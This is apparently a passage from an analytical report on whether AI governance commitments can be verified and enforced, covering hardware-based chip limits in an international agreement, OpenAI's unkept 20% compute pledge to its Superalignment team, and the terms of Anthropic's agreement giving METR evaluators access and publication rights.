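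These commitments would not apply to undeclared chips, and a country that makes chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing ordinary ones. The agreement would therefore still need inspections, and both governments would still need a reason to stay in it. Using a model, Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement is stable if cheating would give a country at most a 75% chance of winning a race for dominance, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance.

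By a rough calculation, those figures would make a country almost indifferent between cheating and complying. Let the present balance be worth 1, and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as worth nothing. Cheating is then worth 0.9 (the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × 0.75 (the chance of winning) × 1.5 (the value of winning), or about 1.01. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68.

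The technology does not exist yet. Ansari lists it among the methods that need research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop it. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the companies started now, a system would be five and a half to eight years away, and Anthropic's leases from SpaceX would expire before then.

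Existing security features on Nvidia's chips are a starting point for checking and enforcing a limit. They can protect a computation from the machine's operator and confirm what software ran. But as of April 2026, according to Ansari, they did not work across several chips at once, and developers train leading models on thousands of chips.

Getting both governments to trust the devices may take as long as engineering them. Each government would have to satisfy itself that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design or added one at the factory. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open, with experts from both sides taking some devices apart to compare them with the plans. They concede that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections and a register of who owns each device, which would make these versions less private than originally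 proposed.

Updates are a further risk. The processors need them to fix security flaws, but whoever controls them might add a rule that the owner never accepted. To prevent this permanently, a design would have to define in advance exactly what future updates may not do. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably can't achieve this. Owners might therefore be more willing to accept chips that only verify claims, or that enforce rules the owner has chosen for a fixed term.

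### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Some limits on compute can be checked without special chips. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team created to stop AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out. Less than a year later, Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then, the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

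The terms of the pledge made it hard to tell when OpenAI was breaking it. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that the company had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If it meant 5%, OpenAI could have been on schedule while providing a quarter of what a listener might have expected. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised reporting by the New Yorker that put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, the team got less than half of even the 5% figure.

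The enforcement condition explains why the pledge was weak from the start. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips, and the company would owe nothing if it fell short. The team saw the shortfall but could do little except complain or leave. Suppose using those chips for products would have earned OpenAI an extra $300 million. Keeping the promise would then have made financial sense only if OpenAI expected resignations and bad publicity to cost it more.

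OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research could have been checked with existing technology. Cloud providers already record how many hours each customer uses a chip, because they bill for it, and Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring now. OpenAI could have promised a number of chip-hours each quarter and let an auditor compare that number with its records. It could also have promised any missing hours to safety researchers elsewhere. It would then have gained nothing by falling short, and those researchers would have had a reason to demand the hours they were owed.

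### What METR may publish about Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, gives an outsider enough access to notice problems and the right to announce them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they hide.

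Outside testers usually get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (January 2026) found that these testers often had limited access to models, limited information and little time.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, although Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies said they worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor.

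The final terms address that worry. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the agreement fixes the categories of permitted redaction in advance, and that the six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. Customer data, legally privileged material and model design remain off limits, though Anthropic says it will generally share design details when the stakes justify it.

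Fixing the categories beforehand matters because a company that could decide afterwards what counts as confidential could remove whatever embarrassed it. METR can compare each cut with the agreed list. Because METR can also object, readers can learn something from its silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic has cut more than it should, and METR would object to 80% of excessive redactions but only 5% of proper ones. If METR publishes a report without objecting, the reader's estimate falls to about 8%, whereas it would stay at 30% if METR had no right to object.

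METR would have to be willing to use that right, even though Anthropic chooses its evaluators and could respond to an objection by picking a less critical one next time. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who have no stake in the company and don't depend on it for money, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

METR's recent conduct is encouraging on this point. On 5 November, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR did this work under an earlier, separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much they had to take on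 trust.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The same problem could arise under the October terms, because the facts that best explain a risk may also be the ones competitors most want. If the agreed categories cover those facts, Anthropic can leave them out of a report without violating the terms.

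Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked the publication of an unfavourable one.

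If Anthropic broke the agreement by stopping a METR report, the breach would almost certainly be detected, because METR would know at once. Anthropic would mainly lose the trust of customers, investors and officials who rely on METR's judgement. The White House accord would add no legal penalty. The promise is therefore likely to be weakest when METR has found something that would damage Anthropic more than a public dispute over censorship would.
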